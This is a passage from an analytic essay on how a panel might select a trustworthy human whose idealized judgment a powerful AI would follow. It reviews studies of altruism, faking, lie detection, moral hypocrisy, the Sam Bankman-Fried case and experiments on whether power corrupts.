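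The problem becomes easier if the judges don't try to measure goodness as a whole. The role needs someone who cares about other people's good for its own sake, and a panel could look for that even if its members disagreed about loyalty or sexual morality. Sun and Schwitzgebel think that narrower traits such as compassion are easier to measure, but still hard. People also agree quite well about which traits count as moral. Students at two American universities gave almost identical answers, with a correlation of 0.98. But people agree less when they describe someone they think is outstanding. PsyPost's *What traits make someone morally exceptional?* reports work by Fleeson and colleagues in which raters' politics and religion significantly affected which qualities they saw as important. A panel drawn from one movement or profession could therefore choose someone who fits its own idea of moral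 excellence.

### Do character scores predict behaviour?

Opinions about character are useful only if they predict what people do. *Moral character in the workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) reports two three-month diary studies and a large survey of adults. People who scored high on moral character thought more about others' needs, felt guilty more readily about their own wrongdoing, and controlled their behaviour better. Those with low scores did more harm at work and gave less help, according to both themselves and their co-workers. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as age, income and whether the employer enforced an ethics code.

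Cohen, Panter and Turan (2013) found in *Predicting Counterproductive Work Behavior from Guilt Proneness* that employees prone to guilt did less to harm their organizations or the people in them. This trait is relevant to choosing a trusted person because guilt affects behavior even when nobody is watching. Guilt proneness has been less studied in people whom no one could punish, a case that belongs under the effects of power.

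The broadest evidence on generosity is a 2020 meta-analysis by Isabel Thielmann, Giuliana Spadaro and Daniel Balliet. It pooled 3,523 results from 770 studies of economic games in which people could share money, cooperate or take advantage of each other. Correlations between 51 personality traits and generous behaviour ran from −0.18 to 0.26, so even the best predictor accounted for only about 7% of the differences between people. The traits that predicted behaviour best tended to be those concerned with exploiting others. By Epstein's reasoning, these figures understate what a trait can predict over a lifetime, because many of the studies measured behaviour in a single game for small stakes. It would still be unwise to treat a personality questionnaire as a strong test.

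Questionnaires also work best when people have no reason to lie. In strategy+business' *How Your Hiring Process Could Predict Unethical Behavior*, the psychologist Taya Cohen says that job applicants may want to hide parts of themselves. She says that she and Yeonjeong Kim are gathering evidence that judges can assess character accurately from answers to open-ended questions. Someone determined to fake good character might still pass such an interview.

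### People with a record of extreme giving

It may be better to start with someone who has already done something extraordinary for others. A few hundred people a year in the United States accept the risks of surgery to give a kidney to a stranger. In 2014, the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 of these donors with 20 other people and found that the donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, was larger on average and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern.

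In 2023 Shawn Rhoads and colleagues studied six groups, including organ and bone marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers and people who had risked their lives to rescue someone. Compared with ordinary volunteers, the altruists were more honest and humble, and their willingness to share money fell less steeply as the recipient became more socially distant. They also felt less personal distress when others were suffering. Members of the public did not predict this pattern when asked what such people would be like, which suggests that intuition may be a poor guide to picking an altruist.

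Law, Syropoulos and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on whether people who donate an organ or tissue to a stranger are also generous in other ways, in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They compared 65 of these donors with 119 effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their donations, and 176 people from the general population. The organ and tissue donors said they gave away 10.5% of their income, and the effective altruists said 15.5%. Both groups also volunteered more than the general population.

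On these measures, the altruists differed from the general population by 0.58 to 1.01 standard deviations. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If giving followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen altruist would be more generous than a randomly chosen member of the public between 66% and 76% of the time. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology but a small one for choosing an individual, because the member of the public would be more generous in roughly a quarter to a third of such comparisons.

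In one laboratory task, people chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who might be a close friend or a stranger. The organ donors gave up more than either of the other groups. In questionnaires, they attached less importance than the general population to whether help is effective. Yet they chose the more effective charities more often when they had money to divide, so someone who relied on the questionnaires would have misjudged them on this point.

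Different traits seem to lead the two kinds of altruist to similar behaviour. The organ donors had more empathy and fewer psychopathic traits than the general population. The effective altruists were better at reasoning tasks but worse at identifying the emotions in written statements. Among the effective altruists, those more willing to change their minds in response to evidence tended to give and volunteer less. This pattern was weaker in the general population, and it also appeared with overall reasoning scores. Law and colleagues suggest that careful reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money. The result complicates indirect normativity, which needs someone both generous and open to argument. Law and colleagues treat it as an exception, since better reasoning generally went with more impartial and effective choices about whom to help.

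These studies have limits that matter for selection. The organ donors came from a network kept by a university laboratory, and people who volunteer for research after giving away a kidney may be unusually generous even among donors. Participants reported their own income and volunteering. Hospitals also screen potential donors, which may partly explain the donors' psychological health. Nobody tested the donors before the operation, so giving an organ may have made them kinder or more attached to the idea of being kind.

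Even so, a record of acts like donating a kidney to a stranger seems to be the best starting point available. Such acts require real sacrifice and go together with other voluntary generosity. But we can't tell from them whether the person would also let strangers disagree with them.

### How common are the dangerous traits?

A selector also needs to know the base rate of bad candidates, meaning the share to expect before anyone is tested. The best figures are for psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of the general adult population and found an average rate of 4.5%. The rate depends heavily on the measure, and was 1.2% with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which trained assessors complete using an interview and the person's records.

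No similar number exists for sadism. American psychiatrists listed sadistic personality disorder as a provisional diagnosis in 1987 and dropped it in 1994, and researchers now usually measure sadism on a scale with no agreed cut-off. In a 2013 experiment by Erin Buckels and colleagues, about a quarter of volunteers chose to put live bugs into a grinder, secretly designed not to harm them, instead of doing another unpleasant job such as cleaning toilets or holding a hand in ice water. They had the highest scores for sadism.

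Neither figure measures the share of people who would make bad use of the role. Most people with psychopathic traits are probably indifferent to others' suffering rather than drawn to it, so they would be more likely to waste the future than to fill it with torture. Killing insects is also very different from still wanting a person to suffer after centuries of reflection. The May 2026 guess for that was 5% to 50%, and these studies do little to narrow it.

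### The best of a thousand candidates

If a panel tests many candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that person will usually be less good than the score suggests. The top scorer's lead comes partly from having a better character than most and partly from luck in the test. Luck accounts for more of the lead when it has a larger effect on scores.

The validity of a test is the correlation between its scores and the trait it is meant to measure. If both follow a bell curve, then measured in standard deviations above the average,

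expected true score of the winner = validity × expected highest score.

If 1,000 people's altruism scores follow a bell curve, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores correlate with true altruism at 0.3, which is close to the correlations in the studies above, the top scorer's true altruism is on average only 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. That person would be more altruistic than about 83% of people, compared with 99.9% if their true altruism matched their score.

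| Candidates | Expected highest score | True score at validity 0.3 | True score at validity 0.5 | True score at validity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

At a validity of 0.3, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has about a 15% chance of being less altruistic than the average person, and only about an 8% chance of being in the top 1% for actual altruism.

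Improving the test can raise the winner's expected score more than adding candidates. At a validity of 0.3, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises that score from 0.97 to 1.46, while keeping the thousand and raising the validity to 0.5 gives 1.62. A panel would therefore do better to study a small number of people for years, drawing on dozens of acquaintances and many separate occasions, than to send a questionnaire to the whole world.

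The formula assumes that altruism varies smoothly, like height, and that the test works as well at the extremes as in the middle, but either assumption could be wrong. The studies of organ donors suggest that a test of extreme altruism may need different questions from a test of ordinary decency, because the public guessed wrong about what the donors are like. Extreme altruism may also have side effects, such as the horror of suffering that might lead a kind person to prefer an empty universe.

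### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

If the quality a role needs is rare, most people who pass a test for it will lack it. The US National Research Council explained this in a 2003 report on the polygraph, or lie detector, which some government agencies use to screen staff. The report gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than anyone should expect in practice. If the examiners set it to catch 80% of the spies, the results are as follows.

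| | Spies | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 |

Of the 1,606 people who fail, only 8 are spies, or about 1 in 200. The examiners can set the test to fail fewer people, so that only 39 innocent employees fail, but then it catches just 2 of the 10 spies.

Now suppose that 10 of the 10,000 are altruists good enough to be trusted, and that an equally accurate test looks for them. With the looser setting, 1,606 people pass, including 8 of the altruists. The stricter setting suits this search much better than it suits spy-hunting, because a panel that needs only one altruist can miss eight. Even so, 41 people pass and only 2 of them are altruists, so a random choice among them would be wrong 95% of the time. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the chance of a correct choice to about 72%. But on average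 only 0.4 of the 10 altruists would pass both tests, so the panel would need to start with about 25,000 people to expect one.

Avoiding a bad person is easier than finding an outstanding one, because most people are not dangerous. If 5% of people would want others to suffer, the low end of the May 2026 guess, then a group of 10,000 includes 500 dangerous people. With the looser setting, a test that screens for them passes 100 of them, along with 7,980 of the others. This lowers the chance of choosing a dangerous person from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 81. At a ratio of 100, that is close to the break-even chance of 1 in 101, but far above the 1 in 1,010 needed to keep 90% of the value.

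A harmless person is about 4.2 times as likely to pass this test as a dangerous one. If three such tests made independent mistakes, a harmless person would be about 74 times as likely to pass all three, which is more than the 53 required. Suppose instead that the test has a validity of 0.3, the dangerous people are the bottom 5% on a bell curve, and the test wrongly rejects 16% of everyone else as before. It then catches only about 36% of the dangerous people. A harmless person is only 1.3 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, and it would take about fifteen independent tests to reach 53.

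Independent tests of character are hard to find because references, questionnaires and donation records all depend on the candidate's self-image and on what they let others see. Someone who wrongly passes one test is more likely to pass the next, so multiplying the tests' error rates as if they were independent makes the candidate look safer than they are. The panel would do better to look for evidence with different weaknesses, such as how the candidate treated people who had no influence over their reputation, or what they did when they expected no one would find out.

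## Could a pretender be told from a sincere altruist?

If a panel offers the trusted role to whoever seems most altruistic, everyone who wants the role has a reason to seem altruistic. That reason is strongest for people who want the world arranged to suit themselves.

### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose every sincere altruist tells the panel "I care about everyone's good", and every pretender says the same. A piece of evidence changes the odds that a candidate is sincere as follows:

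odds after = odds before × (share of altruists who show it ÷ share of pretenders who show it).

Here both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the panel has learned nothing. The strictest standard worked out earlier required a ratio of about 53. Game theorists call this kind of statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it.

Non-binding talk does help in some settings. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites experiments in which strangers playing a game only once came to trust each other, especially when they could talk or show emotion. But the sums in such games are usually small, and many people would rather keep a promise than earn a few dollars by breaking it.

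A personality questionnaire also relies on what people say about themselves. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with people who took the same tests with no job at stake. The applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. They seem to have inflated their scores on the traits they thought employers wanted.

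In 2007, Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan reported less faking. They followed 5,266 people whom a company had rejected for a customer service job and who took the same test again six months later. No more than about 5% improved their scores on any given scale. Either most of them had been honest both times, or they had already exaggerated as much as they dared the first time. The results fit either explanation, and they come from applicants for an ordinary job.

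Even a few exaggerators can spoil a search for the highest scorer. Suppose 10% of candidates exaggerate their altruism enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation. An exaggerator is then about 21 times as likely as an honest candidate to score more than 3.24 standard deviations above the honest average, which is the typical top score among 1,000 honest people. About 70% of the candidates above that level would be exaggerators.

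### The price of copying

Actions can be better evidence than claims if they require enough sacrifice. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal stays honest when sending it is worthwhile for honest signallers but not for dishonest ones. For example, a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging may be worth the effort only for a hungry chick.

Let *c* be what it costs a selfish candidate to act like an altruist, *d* the amount by which the act raises the chance of being chosen, and *V* the value of the role to that candidate. The selfish candidate will copy the altruist whenever

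d × V > c.

The act distinguishes a selfish person from an altruist only if d × V is less than c for the selfish person and the altruist still thinks the act is worth doing. The altruist loses less by doing it, because they care about the people they help.

A manager might want a promotion worth $100,000 to her. Volunteering at a food bank for a hundred Saturdays would raise her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000. But she would dislike the work as much as losing $20,000, so she stays at home. A colleague who cares about the people at the food bank goes anyway, so in this case the Saturdays are good evidence of sincere altruism.

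Now suppose that volunteering on the same Saturdays raises the chance of getting the trusted role by only 1 in 100,000, but a selfish candidate values the role at $10 billion. The expected gain is $100,000, five times the $20,000 cost, so the selfish candidate volunteers too. The table gives c ÷ d, the value of the role above which a selfish candidate gains by copying an altruist.

| Cost of the act to a selfish person | Raises the chance by 1 in 1,000 | Raises the chance by 1 in 100,000 |
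|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (a hundred Saturdays) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| $500,000 (a large share of a career's earnings) | $500 million | $50 billion |
| $5 million (a rich professional's whole fortune) | $5 billion | $500 billion |

If there is no limit to what the role is worth, no sacrifice that a candidate could make is large enough to deter pretenders. The panel could ask for a bigger one, but a sincere altruist with $500,000 can't give away $50 billion, so a large enough demand would exclude sincere candidates as well as pretenders.

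The role's value to a selfish person may have a limit. Someone with modest selfish tastes may already have most of what they want at $100 million, and the right-hand column would deter them. But command over a very powerful AI could bring things money can't buy today, such as centuries of healthy life or safety for one's family, so the limit for a selfish person is probably much higher than any fortune. Some selfish people will also underestimate the role or never think of competing for it.

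The panel could instead reduce *d* by giving little weight to any single act. That weakens the motive to copy, but it also makes little use of the panel's best evidence. The same conflict often arises when people know the target they are judged by.

Another problem is that a sacrifice can be a reliable signal of patience rather than altruism. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people who contribute to a shared project earn trust because they tend to be patient, and patient people will give something up now for the sake of later cooperation. The signal would work even if the project did no good, as with some displays of loyalty. A selfish person who can wait twenty years for a reward would easily pass such a test, so a panel relying on it might weed out impulsive egoists but not disciplined ones.

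### Acts from before the role existed

Someone who gave a kidney to a stranger in 1999 was not competing for this role, because nobody had described it yet. In the formula, *d* was zero as far as the donor knew, so the size of the prize did not affect the decision.

Such evidence could quickly lose its force. If 20% of real altruists make a certain great sacrifice and only 0.2% of other people do, the ratio is 100, which is more than enough. But if the panel then announces that it values this sacrifice, and another 2% of the others make it in order to be chosen, their share rises to 2.2% and the ratio falls to about 9.

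The cut-off date is already slightly unclear, because Yudkowsky's account of extrapolated volition dates from 2004 and Christiano's plan from 2012. Hardly anyone has organized their life around these proposals, so records from recent years are probably still informative, though those records will become less so if the idea spreads.

Past generosity could still have brought ordinary rewards. Barclay and Willer's *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007) tested this with a two-stage game. People first decided how much to give a partner. In some groups, an observer who had seen the amounts could then choose whom to play with next. In others, the observer saw the amounts but could not choose, or saw nothing. People gave most when the observer could choose, apparently competing to be picked.

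Public generosity also seems to bring status. In the first two studies of *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006), group members could benefit either themselves or the group. When everyone could see the contributions, the most generous members gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners. In a third study, high-status members behaved more generously than low-status ones, so people may also be generous partly to keep their status. The stakes in such experiments are tiny, but a philanthropist can gain invitations, influence and friends.

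A person who helps without first working out what they stand to lose seems less likely to be after a reward, so the way people decide might help identify the sincere. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this in two games. In one, players chose whether to look up the exact cost of helping, and in the other, the experimenters timed their decisions. Players were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided, and those who did so were more trustworthy.

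But the result may not be reliable. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one main finding from each of 26 online experiments. The finding they took from the original paper did not replicate among 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original study. The original paper's other findings may hold up, but a panel should not rely on them. And if people do more often help without calculating when others are watching, then such helping is a performance that a pretender can learn.

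### When nobody is watching

Good deeds done in secret earn no reputation, so they are the hardest to explain selfishly. But a panel can't give credit for a deed it doesn't know about, and if it discovers one, the candidate may have meant it to be found. The panel can look for traces that a candidate would not expect anyone to find, or set up a temptation and watch.

Experiments suggest that privacy strongly affects how generous people are. In 2002 Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren gave people money to share with a stranger, and fewer than 20% kept all of it. When people had earned the money by answering test questions, between 70% and 79% kept all of it. When even the experimenters also couldn't tell who had given what, at least 95% did. Most of the drop in giving came from earning the money, and the groups were small, but the experiment suggests that few people give when nobody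 will know.

People seem better at being honest in private than at being generous. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants, most of whom privately rolled a die or tossed a coin and were paid according to what they reported. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. So most people have some scruples that don't depend on the risk of being caught, though participants could gain only a few dollars by lying.

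Hidden tests would work best on people who don't suspect them. Suppose a candidate could steal an amount *g* but thinks there is a chance *s* that the opportunity is a test and that stealing would lose them the role. If the role is worth *V* to them, even a selfish candidate resists when *s* × *V* > *g*. For a role worth $10 billion to them, a one-in-a-million suspicion is enough to deter any theft under $10,000. A perfectly calculating pretender would therefore behave well nearly everywhere for years, even when apparently unobserved.

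Few people can keep up a pretense without ever slipping. They get tired or angry, or drink too much and confide in someone, and hiding their character from a spouse for thirty years must be far harder than hiding it from an interviewer for an hour. This is the best reason to trust long records. A record that covers many bad days rules out most careless pretenders, although the pretenders who remain would be the most self-controlled.

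### A role with nothing in it for the holder

A panel could lower the value of the prize, *V*, instead of making it harder to pretend. *V* has two parts: what the holder would gain personally, and what they would gain from having the world run the way they want. The panel could remove most of the personal part by keeping the holder's name secret, paying nothing, and barring the verdict from giving the holder or their family more than anyone else. Trust law similarly forbids trustees to profit from the money they manage.

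Christiano's 2012 plan already goes some way in this direction, because the living person might gain no power while a calculation used a scan of their brain. A pure egoist might see little point in that, and so have no reason to pretend for decades, unless they cared what happened to the modelled version of themselves.

Removing personal gain does nothing about the second part. A fanatic who wants everyone to live by one scripture gains nothing for themselves and would give up anything for the role. A sadist might too. Like the altruist, both still want the role because they have a large stake in how other people live. These terms would therefore reduce the number of egoists among the candidates but not the number of zealots, and the panel would need other evidence to tell the zealots from the altruists. Cederborg's filter on preferences about other people would help, because it would leave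 a sadist with much less to gain.

The restrictions also have to hold if the person's idealized judgment would reject them. An AI that obeys that judgment would drop the ban on self-dealing if the idealized person considered it a mistake, unless someone had arranged beforehand for the ban to take precedence.

### Catching the lie

An interviewer without special aids or training would probably be little better than chance at telling when a candidate was lying. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged, without such help, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements as true and 47% of the lies as lies.

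A truthful person therefore has a 61% chance of being believed and a liar a 53% chance, a ratio of only 1.15. Reaching a ratio of 53 would take 29 convinced interviewers if their mistakes were independent, but they aren't. In a second analysis, in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differed in skill, whereas some speakers seemed honest whether or not they were telling the truth. A liar who seems honest would probably convince all 29 interviewers.

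Meeting someone in person may not help much. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, students who had never met talked in groups of three and then, without warning, played a game in which they could cooperate with each other or cheat. They couldn't predict who would cheat them, and crossed arms, touching the face and other supposed giveaways didn't predict it either. According to the paper's introduction, evolution would not make this easy, because any voluntary sign of being cooperative is worth faking.

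Later research has found that asking about things that can be checked works much better. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) trained police recruits to hold back the evidence until a suspect had committed to a story, and these recruits were 85% accurate, against 56% for untrained recruits. In 2014 Timothy Levine and colleagues had an expert question 33 people who had been given a chance to cheat in a quiz, and the expert judged all 33 correctly. Several experts then scored about 98% on a further 89 people.

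A panel could use this method on a candidate's past by asking about a charity's accounts or the end of a business partnership, then comparing the answers with documents and other people's memories. But it has nothing to compare with the answer to the most important question, "What would you want if you could have anything?" The polygraph has the same weakness, among others.

### People who believe their own story

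Some candidates would pass every lie-detection test because they aren't lying. The psychologist Daniel Batson began studying this kind of case in the 1990s by having participants, each alone, assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. Across several studies, 70% to 80% of participants gave themselves the better task, though fewer than 10% of them said afterwards that this was the most moral way to decide.

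Batson then added a coin and a note saying that most people thought a coin toss was the fairest method. About half of the participants tossed it, and between 85% and 90% of those who did ended up with the better task. A fair toss would have given it to about half of them. Some had apparently tossed again or reinterpreted the result to get the outcome they wanted. In one version, participants sat facing a mirror after a reminder about fairness, and the tosses came out roughly even.

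These experiments were small, often with about 20 people in a group, and the stake was a raffle ticket, but the pattern is still worrying for a panel. Batson calls it moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral, to oneself as well as to others, while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires. Someone who tossed the coin can truthfully say they used a fair method and may feel good about it, so if asked whether they are fair, they would say yes with a clear conscience.

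Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, has suggested that altruism in general may be a real motive that is active mainly where other people might be watching. Dai adds that pure selfishness can't be the whole story, because if everyone were selfish, nobody would believe anyone's public relations. People who would act on altruism when it requires real sacrifice might be rare. If Dai is right, most altruists would be very poorly suited to the role, because they would be deliberating in private, without the audience that kept their altruism active.

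In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai describes a milder version of the problem, in which people sincerely want to do good but also want status, which others often award before the results are in. Such people tend to play down the risks of their plans, sometimes even to themselves, because admitting a risk means admitting that they may be doing less good than they seem to be. A commenter disagreed, at least about effective altruists and people who work on AI safety, arguing that the way to win respect in those groups is to worry loudly about risks, so people who want status become too cautious. The two accounts are compatible, because in both, people err in the direction their audience rewards.

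Cederborg, replying to Dai, cited private diaries as evidence that people can have motives beyond status. People in past centuries wrote long reflections on whether they deserved hell, with no obvious reader in mind. He then questioned his own example, because someone might have read the diary, and writing it might have helped the diarist seem properly remorseful later. Even so, private papers written long before a search began would be among the better evidence for a panel to read.

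Dai's comments also suggest some signs that would distinguish sincere altruists from people who only appear altruistic. Sincere altruists try hard to find flaws in their own plans, give up power they said they needed only temporarily, and turn down hidden gambles that would benefit themselves but are bad for everyone else. A panel could look for each of these signs in a candidate's career. To check the last one, though, it would have to discover gambles the candidate had kept hidden, which is usually possible only after one has gone wrong.

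### Sam Bankman-Fried

For several years, Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of someone getting rich to give the money away. After studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, reasoning that he could help more people by earning a lot and donating than by working for a charity. He reportedly gave away about half his salary. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and said he would give away almost all his fortune. In 2022 his foundation set out to donate at least $100 million within a year.

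The donations from his salary look like a costly act made before there was a prize to win. They were large compared with his income, and he had no exchange to promote. But some of the money went to effective altruism organizations, and many of Alameda's first staff and some of its early lenders came from that movement. The people best placed to judge his generosity had therefore benefited from it, whatever he intended.

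Supporters made some checks, but few of his character. Sequoia Capital, a leading investment firm, put more than $200 million into FTX. When it later wrote off the whole investment, it told its own investors that it had researched the company thoroughly. The most useful information came from inside Alameda, where about half the staff left in 2018 after a dispute over his management. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leading effective altruists that he was dishonest and reckless. The movement's leaders kept working with him. An outside law firm later found no evidence that people at Effective Ventures, a charity close to him, had known of the fraud.

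FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that the appeals judges compared FTX to his "personal piggy bank". Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political donations and investments, and he falsified records to hide the transfers. At sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial.

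None of this shows whether he was ever an altruist. The appeals court called him the "driving force" of the fraud, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), but it held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he meant anyone to lose money. Customers were defrauded as soon as he moved their funds, even if he firmly believed he would return them. Shortly after the collapse, the *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a written exchange whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it.

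Bankman-Fried may also have been sincere, and his sincerity may have been part of the danger. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to keep taking it. After ten rounds the average outcome is about 1.2 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 1 in 840. A person could hold this view out of concern for everyone and would still be a catastrophic choice for the role. Bankman-Fried stated this view in public while investors and philanthropists were still praising him.

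Bankman-Fried has spent 2026 trying to overturn his conviction and sentence. In February he asked for a new trial, representing himself and offering new witnesses (Bloomberg Law, *Sam Bankman-Fried Asks for New Trial on FTX Fraud Charges*, 2026), and a judge refused. By 8 June he had applied for a pardon (Grinstein, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, 2026). On 12 June the appeals court upheld his conviction and 25-year sentence. In September he petitioned the Supreme Court, which in late October had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case. He still maintains his innocence (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026).

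By then FTX's bankruptcy estate had paid out 105% of approved customer entitlement claims and 120% of smaller "convenience" claims, with both valued at November 2022 cryptocurrency prices. Some customers objected that they had missed the later rise in prices. The repayments are weak evidence about Bankman-Fried's character either way, since Kaplan had already refused to give him credit for money that others might recover.

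For a panel, the most useful part of the story is that half of Alameda's staff left in 2018. They had worked closely with Bankman-Fried before he was famous, and many had shared his stated ideals. Plenty of honest founders also have bitter former colleagues, so a panel that rejected every candidate with such a history would lose some good ones. With thousands of candidates for one place, it could accept that loss.

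## Would power change the person's motives?

Every candidate will have built their record under the constraints of bosses, rivals, laws and neighbours, and the trusted role might remove nearly all of these. The warning that power corrupts combines three claims: power may change what people want, it may let them act on wishes they always had, and bad people may be more eager to get it.

If power changes people's motives, a spotless record from before they had power is poor evidence of how they would use it. If power only reveals motives, a selection panel could give a candidate some power and watch what they do with it. If the problem is who applies, the panel should look among people who haven't applied.

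### Gyges and Acton

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a Lydian shepherd, usually known as Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He goes to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon thinks anyone would do much the same. He argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike, because people are just only when they can't get away with injustice. In this story the ring changes only what the shepherd can do without being caught, not his motives.

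Socrates spends most of the dialogue answering Glaucon and concludes near the end that a person should act justly with or without the ring. For the trusted role, it would be enough if Glaucon were wrong about one person.

In an April 1887 letter to the church historian Mandell Creighton, Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton thought Creighton had been too gentle with the popes. He wanted historians to judge rulers by the same standard as everyone else or, if they made any presumption, by a harsher one. He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, which fits the idea that bad people are the ones who rise. His evidence was the history of popes and kings, who weren't chosen at random, so it can't separate the effect of power on rulers from a tendency for bad people to gain power.

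### Leaders with money to divide

Researchers can remove the effect of ambition by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland. They made 162 of them leaders and gave each leader either one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader received 220 points, worth real money, and each follower received 190. A leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points while the followers lost 180.

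This design follows Sturm and Antonakis's review *Interpersonal Power*, which defines power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Leaders had more discretion when they had more options, and could impose their will on more people when they had more followers. Leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice about 39% of the time, compared with about 78% for leaders with three followers and four options.

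In a second experiment, the team asked 270 students what a responsible leader ought to do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the even split, and 3% the selfish option. The team told everyone these results, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each, starting with one follower. After five rounds, 72 leaders gained two more followers, and after ten rounds those 72 could also choose the very selfish option.

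Most leaders whose power grew went back on what they had said. Among those who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, only 19% avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the leaders whose power stayed small. The estimated chance of behaving selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% for leaders who gained power. For the others it stayed between 13% and 15%, so being in charge for longer did not by itself make them more selfish.

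Students who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but they changed about as much as the others when their power grew. The high-power group had only 72 leaders, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. Selfish choices increased more with power among leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) similarly found that power increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone. Both testosterone results come from modest samples, and neither is a good reason to screen candidates by testosterone level.

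It isn't clear that anyone's motives changed, though, because the extra power also made selfishness more attractive. When a leader with one follower took 50 extra points, the follower lost 60. With three followers, each lost only 20 for the same gain. The fourth option also tripled what a selfish leader could gain. Leaders may have resisted the smaller temptation and given in to the larger one without any change in their motives.

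In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the first experiment with students at another European university and analysed data from 149 leaders. The table gives the share who made a selfish choice. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are simple percentages.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
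| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the newer experiment, having more options roughly doubled selfish choices, but having more followers made no clear difference. The experiment therefore replicated only the part of the Swiss result that a bigger temptation explains most easily.

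Giurge and colleagues also tested whether power changed how the leaders thought. After learning how much power they had, but before dividing any money, the leaders considered three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient a fatal dose of painkillers. They ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and the researchers scored how much weight the leaders put on principles such as justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, on a scale where the average was 39. That is about half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen leader with three followers would score lower than a randomly chosen leader with one roughly 64% of the time.

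This is the most worrying laboratory result for indirect normativity, because moral reasoning is what the trusted person would have to do, and no one had paid these leaders to reason in a particular way. But it is one experiment on students. Having more followers lowered the scores without clearly affecting how leaders split the money, and a possible indirect link between the two disappeared in several of the researchers' checks. No one knows whether the drop would continue from three followers to eight billion.

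### Does power bring out what is already there?

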